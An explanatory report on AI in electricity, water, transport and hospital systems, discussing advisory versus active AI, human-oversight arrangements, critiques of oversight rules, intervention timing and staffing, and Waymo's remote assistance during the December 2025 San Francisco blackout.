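# Human oversight and physical risk when AI runs or advises utilities, transport and hospitals

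## Where AI sits in the control of physical services

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, chiefly electricity, water, transport and hospitals. Computers have run large parts of it for decades. They start pumps, time traffic signals and control drug infusions, mostly by following rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data. Companies and hospitals now use it to forecast demand, sort alarms and read scans, and in some places it moves equipment or vehicles directly. The harm a wrong output can do depends largely on where it enters the chain of control and whether a person has to act before anything physical happens.

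### The control loop

In a reservoir on a hill above a town, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer in a cabinet by the pump. An engineer has set the controller to switch the pump on when the level falls to 2 metres and off when it reaches 4 metres. The pump is the actuator, the part that changes the physical world. As the water rises, the sensor sends a new reading and the controller checks it against the two levels again. Engineers call this repeating cycle a control loop. The gap between the levels protects the pump, which would start and stop constantly and soon burn out if there were a single target level.

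The operator, meaning the person at the controls, is outside the circle. (The company that runs the service is called the operating organisation.) The operator sees the level on a screen, perhaps alongside dozens of other reservoirs, and hears an alarm if the level leaves its band. The operator can change the two numbers or run the pump by hand, but on an ordinary day does neither.

The software that connects the screen to the distant equipment is called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. A power grid has the same arrangement on a larger scale. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a control room where SCADA monitors and controls the network while a second set of programs, the energy management system, calculates the state of the grid now and after a possible failure. The operators have to keep generation equal to demand from moment to moment because a grid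 stores very little energy, unlike a reservoir, which holds hours of spare supply.

### Operational technology, safety and security

The sensor, the controller, the pump and the operator's screens are operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that measure or move physical things. The payroll system at head office is information technology (IT). A ten-second freeze is an inconvenience on an office server, but on a controller it may leave a motor running.

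OT also tends to be old, and its data can mislead anyone who does not know the plant. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of AI in electricity transmission and distribution, notes that a "0" in a SCADA record may mean that the sensor is offline. At the reservoir, software that read that zero as the water level would start the pump even if the tank were full.

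This section takes its definitions of safety and security from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies. Safety means that equipment does not injure people or damage property. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that aims to keep equipment safe when something fails. Security means that information and the systems holding it are protected from tampering and stay confidential, unaltered and available.

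Safety and security can fail separately. A level sensor that corrodes and sticks at 3 metres can flood the road below the reservoir without any intruder being involved. Someone who copies the plant's wiring diagrams has breached its security but not yet hurt anyone. If an intruder raises the 4-metre limit to 6 metres, the security failure becomes a safety failure. Cyber-physical risk is the chance that a fault or interference in software causes injury, damage or loss of service in the physical world. It includes both the stuck sensor's effect on the software and the intruder's change to the limit.

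### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly draw a plant as a stack of levels, with the machinery at the bottom and the business offices at the top. The usual version is the Purdue Model. CISA and its partners give examples of AI at each level, and this report adds equivalent examples for a reservoir.

| Level | What it contains | At the reservoir | AI uses in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump | Source of data for training models and for spotting significant deviations |
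| 1, local controllers | Computers that regulate one process | The controller in its cabinet | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA and operator screens for one process | The operator's display | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Systems covering a whole site, including the archive of past readings | Records from every pump | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
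| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT | Budgets, work orders, staff rosters | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

A safe state is the condition a system should fall back to when it cannot continue normally. It can be hard to identify. For example, switching off a town's water pump prevents a flood, but after enough hours the taps run dry.

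The examples mix established uses with potential ones, so the list is not a count of what is in use. Predictive models typically sit at Levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, while language models sit in the business layers and, if they use plant data at all, work on copies exported from the OT network. Suppliers can change this pattern. CISA and its partners point out that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that some of those need an internet connection to function. An operating organisation can therefore acquire AI at Level 1 by replacing a worn-out controller, without anyone having made a decision about AI.

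### Kinds of AI

CISA and its partners use "AI" broadly enough to include the fixed step-by-step logic that controllers have run for decades, so the reservoir's two-level rule would qualify. A count of utilities "using AI" can therefore mean very little. The guide focuses on newer techniques, which differ in what they produce.

Predictive machine learning models take in measurements or images and return a number or a category, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a bearing fails this month. They learn the relationship between input and output from past examples. They can be tested fairly directly, for example by comparing a demand forecast with the next day's meter readings.

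A large language model (LLM) takes a request in ordinary language, sometimes with images, and generates a reply. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The reply can also be fluent but false, a fault known as hallucination. CISA and its partners advise against leaving safety decisions in OT to such models.

AI agents are programs that act on their own. They can query a database, launch a simulation or change a setting, then use the result to choose the next step. Many are built around a language model, though an agent can also combine other techniques.

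### Advisory and active AI

These labels don't show how much control the software has. Suppose a model forecasts that a heatwave will double the town's normal water use tomorrow. If the forecast appears on a screen and the operator raises the pump's starting level, the model is advisory AI, meaning its output affects the physical process only if a person acts on it. If the forecast instead goes straight to the controller, which changes the starting level automatically, the model is active AI, meaning its output changes the physical process without a person approving each action. The mathematics may be identical in both cases. The distinction also doesn't depend on how closely someone watches the active version.

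AI that only advises can still contribute to harm. If a leak detector misses a leak, no repair crew goes out. When an operator approves every suggestion within a second, the system is close to acting on its own, even if its documentation calls it advisory. The distinction between advising and acting is most useful for asking what physically happens if nobody responds to a given product.

### In the grid control room

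Forecasting is the established use of AI in physical services. Electricity companies predicted demand with statistics long before the present interest in AI, and now also use machine learning to do so. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such tools in operation at the grid operator, which manages about 90 per cent of the electricity load in Texas. They predict how much charge the batteries on the grid hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Each forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, and a neural network produces an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use a web page to analyse trends in the results, so the tools are advisory.

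The same document shows that older automation has weaknesses too. ERCOT uses fixed rules to catch price anomalies in its market. Most of these anomalies come from bad input data in the program that dispatches generators, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. In August 2025 a machine-learning replacement was still in development. ERCOT described language models only as a possible way to recommend emergency steps, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

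Language models reached control rooms later and have mostly stayed at the trial stage. In 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the paper described a great deal of research and many new products at a time when the grid was becoming more complex. ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from an international group of grid operators, described custom chat assistants that answered employees' questions about desk procedures and company policy, but automated support for operating decisions was still being researched.

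The eGridGPT project at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory was an early attempt at such support. It was designed for operators facing long rulebooks and more frequent emergencies. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, and energy emergency alerts of the most serious grade rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023. In the design, a language model searches the procedures and proposes actions, a physics-based simulation of the grid (a "digital twin") tests them, and the system recommends one to the operator. Choi and colleagues leave the final decision with a person because the system cannot carry out its own suggestions and because software cannot be legally accountable. They tested the model on a much simpler task, matching equipment names between the databases for live operations and long-term planning, where the same item often has two different names. A simulation run on the converted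 data then closely matched one from the operations system. This is useful clerical work, but it is little evidence of how good the system's advice would be in an emergency.

California's grid operator has piloted an advisory tool that applies language models to requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the pilot, run with the software company OATI. Without the tool, staff read structured data and free-text reports by hand, often in a hurry, to work out how each outage would affect the grid. The tool pulls out the relevant terms, links them to other system data and summarises the result. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the preparation included months of listening sessions with more than 200 of the organisation's staff, and the tool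 is meant to cut the overhead of the work rather than to predict anything. California ISO's *2025 year in review* still described it as a pilot.

*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a set of slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, describes an alarm assistant for control-room operators. An operator types a question in plain English, such as which voltage alarms are active, and receives a table, a diagram and an explanation. The online demonstration began with a single substation, and the 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. The assistant uses a language model with control-room data, well below the business layers where CISA and its partners usually place such models. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", which is a strong claim for a demonstration.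 Separation should stop the model from altering the readings, but the model still generates the explanation, which can be wrong even when the table is correct.

Agents are also used in planning, where their work is reviewed before it can affect the grid. With another EPRI prototype, an engineer states an objective, the software drafts a scope of work for approval, and several agents then set up simulations, fix simple modelling faults and write a report. The agents act freely within a model of the grid, but their role for the grid itself is advisory. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, has a related project with Hitachi to speed up the studies that new power stations need before they can connect, which take 18 to 27 months. Southwest Power Pool says that AI could cut that time by up to 80 per cent. Stewart and colleagues reported that pilots would begin in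 the winter of 2025–26, with the conventional study still available for comparison.

Active AI on the grid is harder to find. The clearest case in the Idaho review is Entergy Louisiana, which uses data from customers' smart meters to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failing. These predictions are advisory, since a crew has to replace the transformer, but the system also has an active role because it reroutes power and isolates faults automatically. Stewart and colleagues repeat a trade-press figure of 536 prevented outages and more than 48,000 avoided outage minutes. Prevented outages are difficult to count, and the figure does not separate the effect of the automatic switching from that of the crews' work.

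In California and other fire-prone regions, utilities pair sensors with AI models that flag dangerous conditions near power lines, and a warning can lead to a line being shut off. The AI's role is advisory if someone has to approve the shut-off, and active otherwise. Stewart and colleagues also list a commercial product under "autonomous grid control", although its being on the market is weak evidence that a utility relies on it. They judged that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation.

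By late 2026, AI's role in running the grid had changed less than the publicity might suggest. In July, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding tools to support grid operators in real time. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found utilities using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and the difficulty of auditing them were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, goes further and describes AI as becoming essential to managing the grid. That seems fair for forecasting, but the published deployments support a much weaker claim about opening and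 closing breakers.

### Water, vehicles and hospitals

Pendleton and colleagues also warn that pipes might run dry if an AI-enabled control system failed at a water utility. A failure could cause this directly only if the AI controlled equipment, and most of the AI that water companies use is advisory. Models forecast demand, search flow and pressure readings for signs of a leak, and find cracks in video from inside sewers, and a person then decides whether to dig. The main exception is pump scheduling. Some packages work out the cheapest hours to run each pump and send the schedule straight to the controllers. Many of these packages use conventional optimisation without machine learning, and the controllers usually still apply their own water-level limits.

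Driverless taxis are at the other extreme. Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells rides to the public in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The software steers, brakes and chooses its path many times a second, and no person approves the individual movements. This is active AI in routine commercial service, and it runs the entire loop, with cameras, radar and laser scanners as the sensors and the steering and brakes as the actuators. Remote staff can provide guidance when the software cannot make sense of a situation, but they do not drive the car in the ordinary sense.

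Hospitals have both types, often on the same ward. Sepsis alerts are advisory and in routine use. A model takes the patient's vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record, calculates a risk score and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. The alert doesn't change the patient's care until somebody orders a test or a drug.

Imaging software is also routine, and radiology accounts for most of the AI-enabled devices the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. A typical product examines a head scan for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist, who makes the diagnosis. Some products also move the suspicious scan to the front of the radiologist's queue without needing anyone's approval, which makes other patients wait a little longer.

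Software in dosing devices can act directly on the body. Most infusion pumps on hospital wards deliver the rate a clinician has programmed, and systems that adjust anaesthesia automatically are still largely confined to research. Automated insulin delivery, by contrast, is an everyday product for people with diabetes, who mostly use it at home. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. With most models, the wearer still has to tell the system about meals. Depending on the maker, the algorithm may use ordinary control mathematics or include learned components. Either way, the device is active and works like the reservoir system, using a pump to keep a level within a set range, usually without human intervention.

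## What a person in the loop can be asked to do

An automated insulin pump acts without its wearer's approval, while a sepsis alert changes nothing until a nurse or doctor responds. A hospital could truthfully say that both have "human oversight". The phrase covers several jobs that need different information and powers, and a person may be well placed to do one but unable to do another.

### Four arrangements

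*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways of dividing work between people and AI in critical infrastructure. With no person in the loop, the system acts by itself within limits people set beforehand. With a human on the loop, the system still acts by itself, but a person watches and can interrupt or take over. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human in command, people set the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the system acts.

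The table shows these arrangements applied to the reservoir pump, assuming an AI model now forecasts the town's demand and chooses the water level at which the pump starts.

| Arrangement | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| No person in the loop | Routine operation, and corrections too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, provided other safeguards keep it safe | The model changes the starting level overnight and nobody looks |
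| Human on the loop | Steady operation and predictive maintenance, where the system is stable but might misread a physical anomaly | The model changes the level; the operator sees the change and can reverse it |
| Human in the loop | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, and other decisions where an error could do major harm | The model proposes a level; the controller keeps the old one until the operator accepts |
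| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery, where someone must answer politically, legally and ethically for the trade-offs | Managers let the model move the level between 2 and 3 metres, and decide which districts lose water first in a drought |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the line between "on" and "in" the loop as the crucial one. If the operator is away from the desk, an on-the-loop system applies the new level anyway, while an in-the-loop system keeps the old one. Neither result is always safer. An approval step protects against a wrong action but not against a failure to act, so if a heatwave is coming and nobody approves the higher level, the tank may run low.

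Advisory AI has a human in the loop, while active AI has a human on the loop or none. Command can be combined with any of these arrangements because someone always chose the system's limits, even the old controller's fixed limits of 2 and 4 metres. Sharma and Pursiainen expect real systems to switch between arrangements or run several at once. They make approval the default for hospitals. For energy, water and transport, they prefer supervision in routine work, with approval or command as the stakes rise.

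These recommendations are based on literature and technical standards, not trials, and the examples are mostly robots, such as drones that inspect pylons. For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval or command in emergencies, but a car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for approval. By their own criterion of response time, the car should brake without a person in the loop. Approval makes more sense for what the car does after it has stopped.

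### Scales of automation

A ten-level scale still widely used to grade how people and computers divide work comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. In the scale's usual form, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts first and is less and less obliged to inform the person, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

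Level 6 is easy to confuse with level 5 because both would appear on the reservoir operator's screen as a message with a button beside it. If the operator doesn't respond, the change goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. A company that describes its system as "human in the loop" may have built either.

A single ladder also doesn't show which part of the job the computer is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A leak detector does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, but it doesn't dig up the pipe. The original reservoir controller did all four, although its analysis only compared two numbers.

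Under this scheme, "in the loop" refers only to the step between selecting an action and carrying it out. At one water company, the operator who approves a new pump level may have read the gauge and estimated tomorrow's demand independently. At another, software may have done all the earlier work, so the operator sees only the model's recommendation. Both operators are in the loop, but only the first could notice that the recommendation is based on a bad reading.

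Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Someone who used to run a pump now supervises software that runs it, which takes different skills. A set of slides hosted by NASA describes the resulting trade-off, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people have lost track of the situation. The slides propose transparency, meaning the system shows people more of what it is doing, as a way to reduce the problems without losing the benefits.

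### Aims and layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work is often spread across an organisation, and technology may support it. Under this definition, oversight is more effective the more it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

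Oversight must be "deliberate", so if a nurse happens to notice a wrong dose and prevents harm, the hospital cannot count that as oversight unless it gave someone the task and the training. Oversight is also measured by its effectiveness, so having a person present is not in itself proof of oversight.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims. The first is handover, in which a person takes control from the AI when it fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second, error detection, is harder because the system may keep running normally while its output is wrong, so the person has to notice the problem and decide whether to override. The third is synergy, which requires the person to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and AI together do better than either would alone.

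A made-up example shows the difference between the last two. Software reading head scans misses 5 bleeds out of 100, and a radiologist working alone misses 8. When the two work together, the radiologist catches 3 of the software's 5 misses but wrongly dismisses 4 bleeds it had found, so the pair misses 6. The radiologist has detected real errors and done better than when working alone, but patients would have been slightly safer if the radiologist had left the software's findings unchanged.

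People can also oversee a system over different periods of time, which Gaube and colleagues call layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer or safety officer looks at results across many patients and may have the model retrained. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by using patient reports to require retraining.

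The slower layers can catch faults that nobody could see in a single case. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model begins to miss slightly more bleeds, each radiologist might see one or two of the extra misses and not notice a pattern. A safety officer with three months of figures could recognise model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when patients or equipment come to differ from those in the training data. But the officer cannot help the patient being scanned, and relies on radiologists to report what they find.

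Gaube and colleagues turned their scheme into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The template worked well for finding gaps on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether filling them reduced harm.

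### The stop button test

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective if and only if the person doing it has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the person's decisions by default. Liu and Xu (2025) similarly argue in *Human-controllable AI* that if a doctor disputes the conclusion of diagnostic software, the doctor's correction has to take effect. Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and follow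 through, which people may be unable to do when they are exhausted or when the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other interests.

Now suppose the reservoir's level sensor sticks at 3 metres while the pump is running. Based on that reading, the AI system leaves the pump on, and the water keeps rising. The operator is rested and conscientious, and has a button that cuts power to the motor, but the only level on the screen comes from the stuck sensor. Nothing looks wrong, so the operator doesn't press the button, and the road floods. The operator had causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, but lacked epistemic access.

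This operator is not effective against an overflow, as Sterz and colleagues define the term. A second sensor or a camera on the overflow pipe would help, but an explanation of the model's reasoning would not, because the model uses the same false reading. The operator might still be effective against other dangers, such as a jammed pump that shows up as a surge in the motor's current.

The test gives a different result if the sensor sticks at 3 metres while the pump is off. The tank then slowly drains, and a stop button is useless even to an operator who knows what is happening, because the operator needs a way to start the pump. The conditions therefore have to be checked separately for each danger, since shutting the system down prevents only some of them.

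Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An organisation could exploit that vagueness by declaring almost any control room sufficient. But their account has a practical advantage over a measure based on harm. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether the operator's screen and the AI depend on the same sensor. Showing that oversight had reduced serious accidents could take years, because they are rare at a well-run plant.

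### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that many rules on human oversight do more harm than good. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument can be set out in five steps:

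1. These rules allow governments to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions.
2. That condition protects the public only if people can catch the algorithm's errors and supply the judgement it lacks.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
5. It still reassures legislators, courts and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

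Most of the dispute is about the third step. Green cites research in which people deferred to automated output or overrode it in the wrong cases, and training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. He also cites a study in which transparency, the remedy proposed in the NASA slides, made people worse at catching a model's mistakes. He thinks the underlying problem is that organisations buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

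One of Green's main examples for the fifth step is a Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries about errors and bias remain if it is.

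Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, and only some of it applies to physical services. A judge may wait years to learn whether a prediction about a defendant was right, and never learns it if the defendant stays in jail, whereas an operator with a second gauge can check a water level in minutes. A forecast of tomorrow's demand is closer to the judge's problem, because the operator has no measurement to check it against when approving it. Approving a forecast is therefore a much weaker safeguard than checking a reading, even if the same operator does both.

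The argument does count against Sharma and Pursiainen's rule of requiring human approval where errors would be worst. Severe consequences are a good reason to want a check, but they don't show that the person at the screen can provide one.

Defenders of human oversight usually reply that people can design it well and measure whether it works. Sterz and colleagues warn against abandoning it altogether and describe one promising design. The software produces a set of possible answers that has a known probability, say 95 per cent, of containing the right one. The system proceeds without a person if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. Restricting the person's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. However, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set it up, so it would offer little protection during an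 unfamiliar fault.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, recommends designing the overseer's job to be motivating and satisfying, so that overseers see their contribution as meaningful. This could encourage fitting intentions but cannot guarantee them.

Green regards the possible improvement as an open empirical question. He wants developers to test people and the algorithm together before adoption, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and to keep monitoring afterwards. A water company could run a similar test in a simulator by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones. It would then compare the operator alone, the model alone and the two together, counting missed faults and needless overrides.

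The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Green criticises human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which is only the real-time layer in Gaube and colleagues' scheme. He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human checks work, and win public approval. He doesn't want a person involved in every decision either. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he favours mostly automatic decisions and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

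The reply shows that oversight can work in some settings, but it doesn't justify a rule that assumes it works everywhere. Oversight is also hard to measure, and Gaube and colleagues concede that standard evaluation methods may not be adequate for something that depends on people, software and organisation all at once. Green's default of treating the human check as ineffective seems right until an operating organisation has tested its own arrangement.

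A successful test would not answer all of Green's objections. He argues that even perfect oversight would lend respectability to systems that are unjust in themselves, and he counts police facial recognition as one. This argument is weaker for a water pump, since hardly anyone objects to the pumping itself when it is done accurately.

### Blame and the nearest person

Oversight rules can also change who takes the blame. In 2019 the researcher M. C. Elish described the human operator as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest an accident in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations that built and chose it. Green, and Gaube and colleagues, draw on her work when they warn that oversight can turn staff into scapegoats.

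Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put such a system into use.

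Fear of blame can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must account for their decisions may pay closer attention. But if staff have to file a report every time they override the system, they may let a doubtful output through because accepting it requires no explanation.

At the flooded reservoir, an investigator would find an operator on duty, a working stop button and a log showing that nobody pressed it. Reporting that the operator failed to intervene would be accurate but very misleading, because the operator had no way of knowing the water was rising. Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, though they caution against reading this as a legal definition. The operator lacked epistemic access and so was not responsible for failing to stop the water. Their account also allows several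 people to share responsibility. A manager who had refused a request for a second sensor, knowing what it was for, would have met all three conditions.

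## Whether there is time, and staff enough, to intervene

A second gauge would have shown the reservoir operator that the water was rising, but the road could still have flooded if the tank overflowed before the operator could stop the pump. An operator with ten other alarms might also have reached this one too late. An operating organisation can estimate both kinds of delay in advance with simple arithmetic.

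### The time budget

To intervene in time, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, decide what to do and do it, all before the process causes harm.

Suppose an inlet valve jams open and a tank will overflow in 20 minutes. The operator takes 3 minutes to notice, 6 to diagnose the fault, 2 to decide and 4 to close a second valve by hand. That makes 15 minutes, which leaves 5 to spare.

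If the inflow is twice as fast and no water is leaving the tank, the tank overflows in 10 minutes. An operator working at the same speed as before has found the cause by then but is still deciding what to do, so water runs over the top for 5 minutes before the second valve closes.

If the tank is also supplying the town, doubling the inflow cuts the time to intervene by more than half, because the tank fills at the difference between inflow and outflow. With 100 litres a second coming in and 40 going out, the tank gains 60 litres a second. Doubling the inflow raises the gain to 160, so the original 20 minutes shrink to seven and a half.

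AI could shorten some of these steps. Software that immediately detected the jammed valve and identified it correctly would save up to 9 minutes, enough to prevent the overflow in the 10-minute case. But it would save all 9 only if the operator accepted the diagnosis without checking it. It also would not shorten the 4 minutes spent closing the valve. A careful time budget would use the times of a slow night shift, because some responses take much longer than the 15-minute average.

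### From milliseconds to hours

A short circuit on a high-voltage line can destabilise the grid in a fraction of a second. Automatic protection typically opens the breakers within about a tenth of a second, before anyone in the control room could read an alarm. People can choose the settings beforehand and investigate afterwards, but they take no part in the response.

On the road, a person usually has only a few seconds to intervene. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after small rounding errors caused its driving system to shut down. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts the crash within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. That might have been enough time to brake for someone already watching the road, but probably not for someone who first had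 to look up.

Hospital staff often have minutes to intervene, but the time varies widely. A patient who stops breathing can suffer brain damage in about five minutes, while sepsis usually develops over hours. A nurse two rooms away may therefore be an adequate safeguard against sepsis but a poor one when a patient stops breathing.

A reservoir with hours of spare supply leaves time to phone a colleague or drive out and read the gauge. People still miss problems in slow processes, mostly because nothing looks urgent. The spare hours don't help if nobody notices the falling level until the taps run dry.

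### How a queue grows

The time budget assumes that somebody is free to start. Whether that is true depends on the load, which has a standard textbook formula:

load = requests per hour × handling time in hours ÷ number of staff

The staff can keep up on average if the load is below 1, but if it is above 1, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

If a control room has six operators who take an average of two minutes per request, each can handle 30 requests an hour and the room can handle 180. The waiting times below assume that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others.

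| Requests per hour | Load | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.33 | The average wait is under a second |
| 170 | 0.94 | The average wait is about five minutes |
| 240 | 1.33 | The queue grows by 60 an hour |

At 170 requests an hour the operators can still keep up, but a five-minute wait would use up the whole margin in the original tank example. At 240, the backlog after an hour is 60 requests. If the operators take them in order, a new request waits 20 minutes, by which time the tank would have overflowed.

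The delay also continues after the surge ends. When requests fall back to 60 an hour, the operators can handle 120 more an hour than arrive, so they need another half hour to clear the backlog. Sorting requests by urgency would let them check the tank sooner but would not increase the number of requests they can handle.

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo's driverless taxis depend on a control room of this kind, spread over four sites. When a situation is ambiguous, the driving software sends a question to a pool of remote agents. An available agent with the right training answers, and the software decides whether to use the answer. The agents don't watch any particular car between questions, so they are "in the loop" only when a car waits for their reply, rather than "on the loop" supervising the driving.

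Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a question and its answer spend roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 4 to 7 metres in that time.

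That delay would be serious for somebody steering remotely. Waymo replies that its agents only advise the software, which keeps control while it waits for an answer and handles any emergency manoeuvre itself. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, describes a similar division of work. It assumes in its safety requirements that a remote specialist may fail to respond, in which case the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

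The reply is convincing about collisions, because nobody is relying on an agent to brake. It is less convincing about bad advice, since a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. It also leaves out the time a request waits for a free agent and the time the agent takes to answer, neither of which is part of signal delay. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance, that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but that average comes mostly from ordinary days and is a poor guide to how long the exchange would take in an emergency.

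### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

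Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. By the company's account, it also worked for the first few hours of this one. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

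The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals. The count of successful crossings is also a poor measure, because a car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes counts as a single failure among thousands of crossings but holds up everyone behind it.

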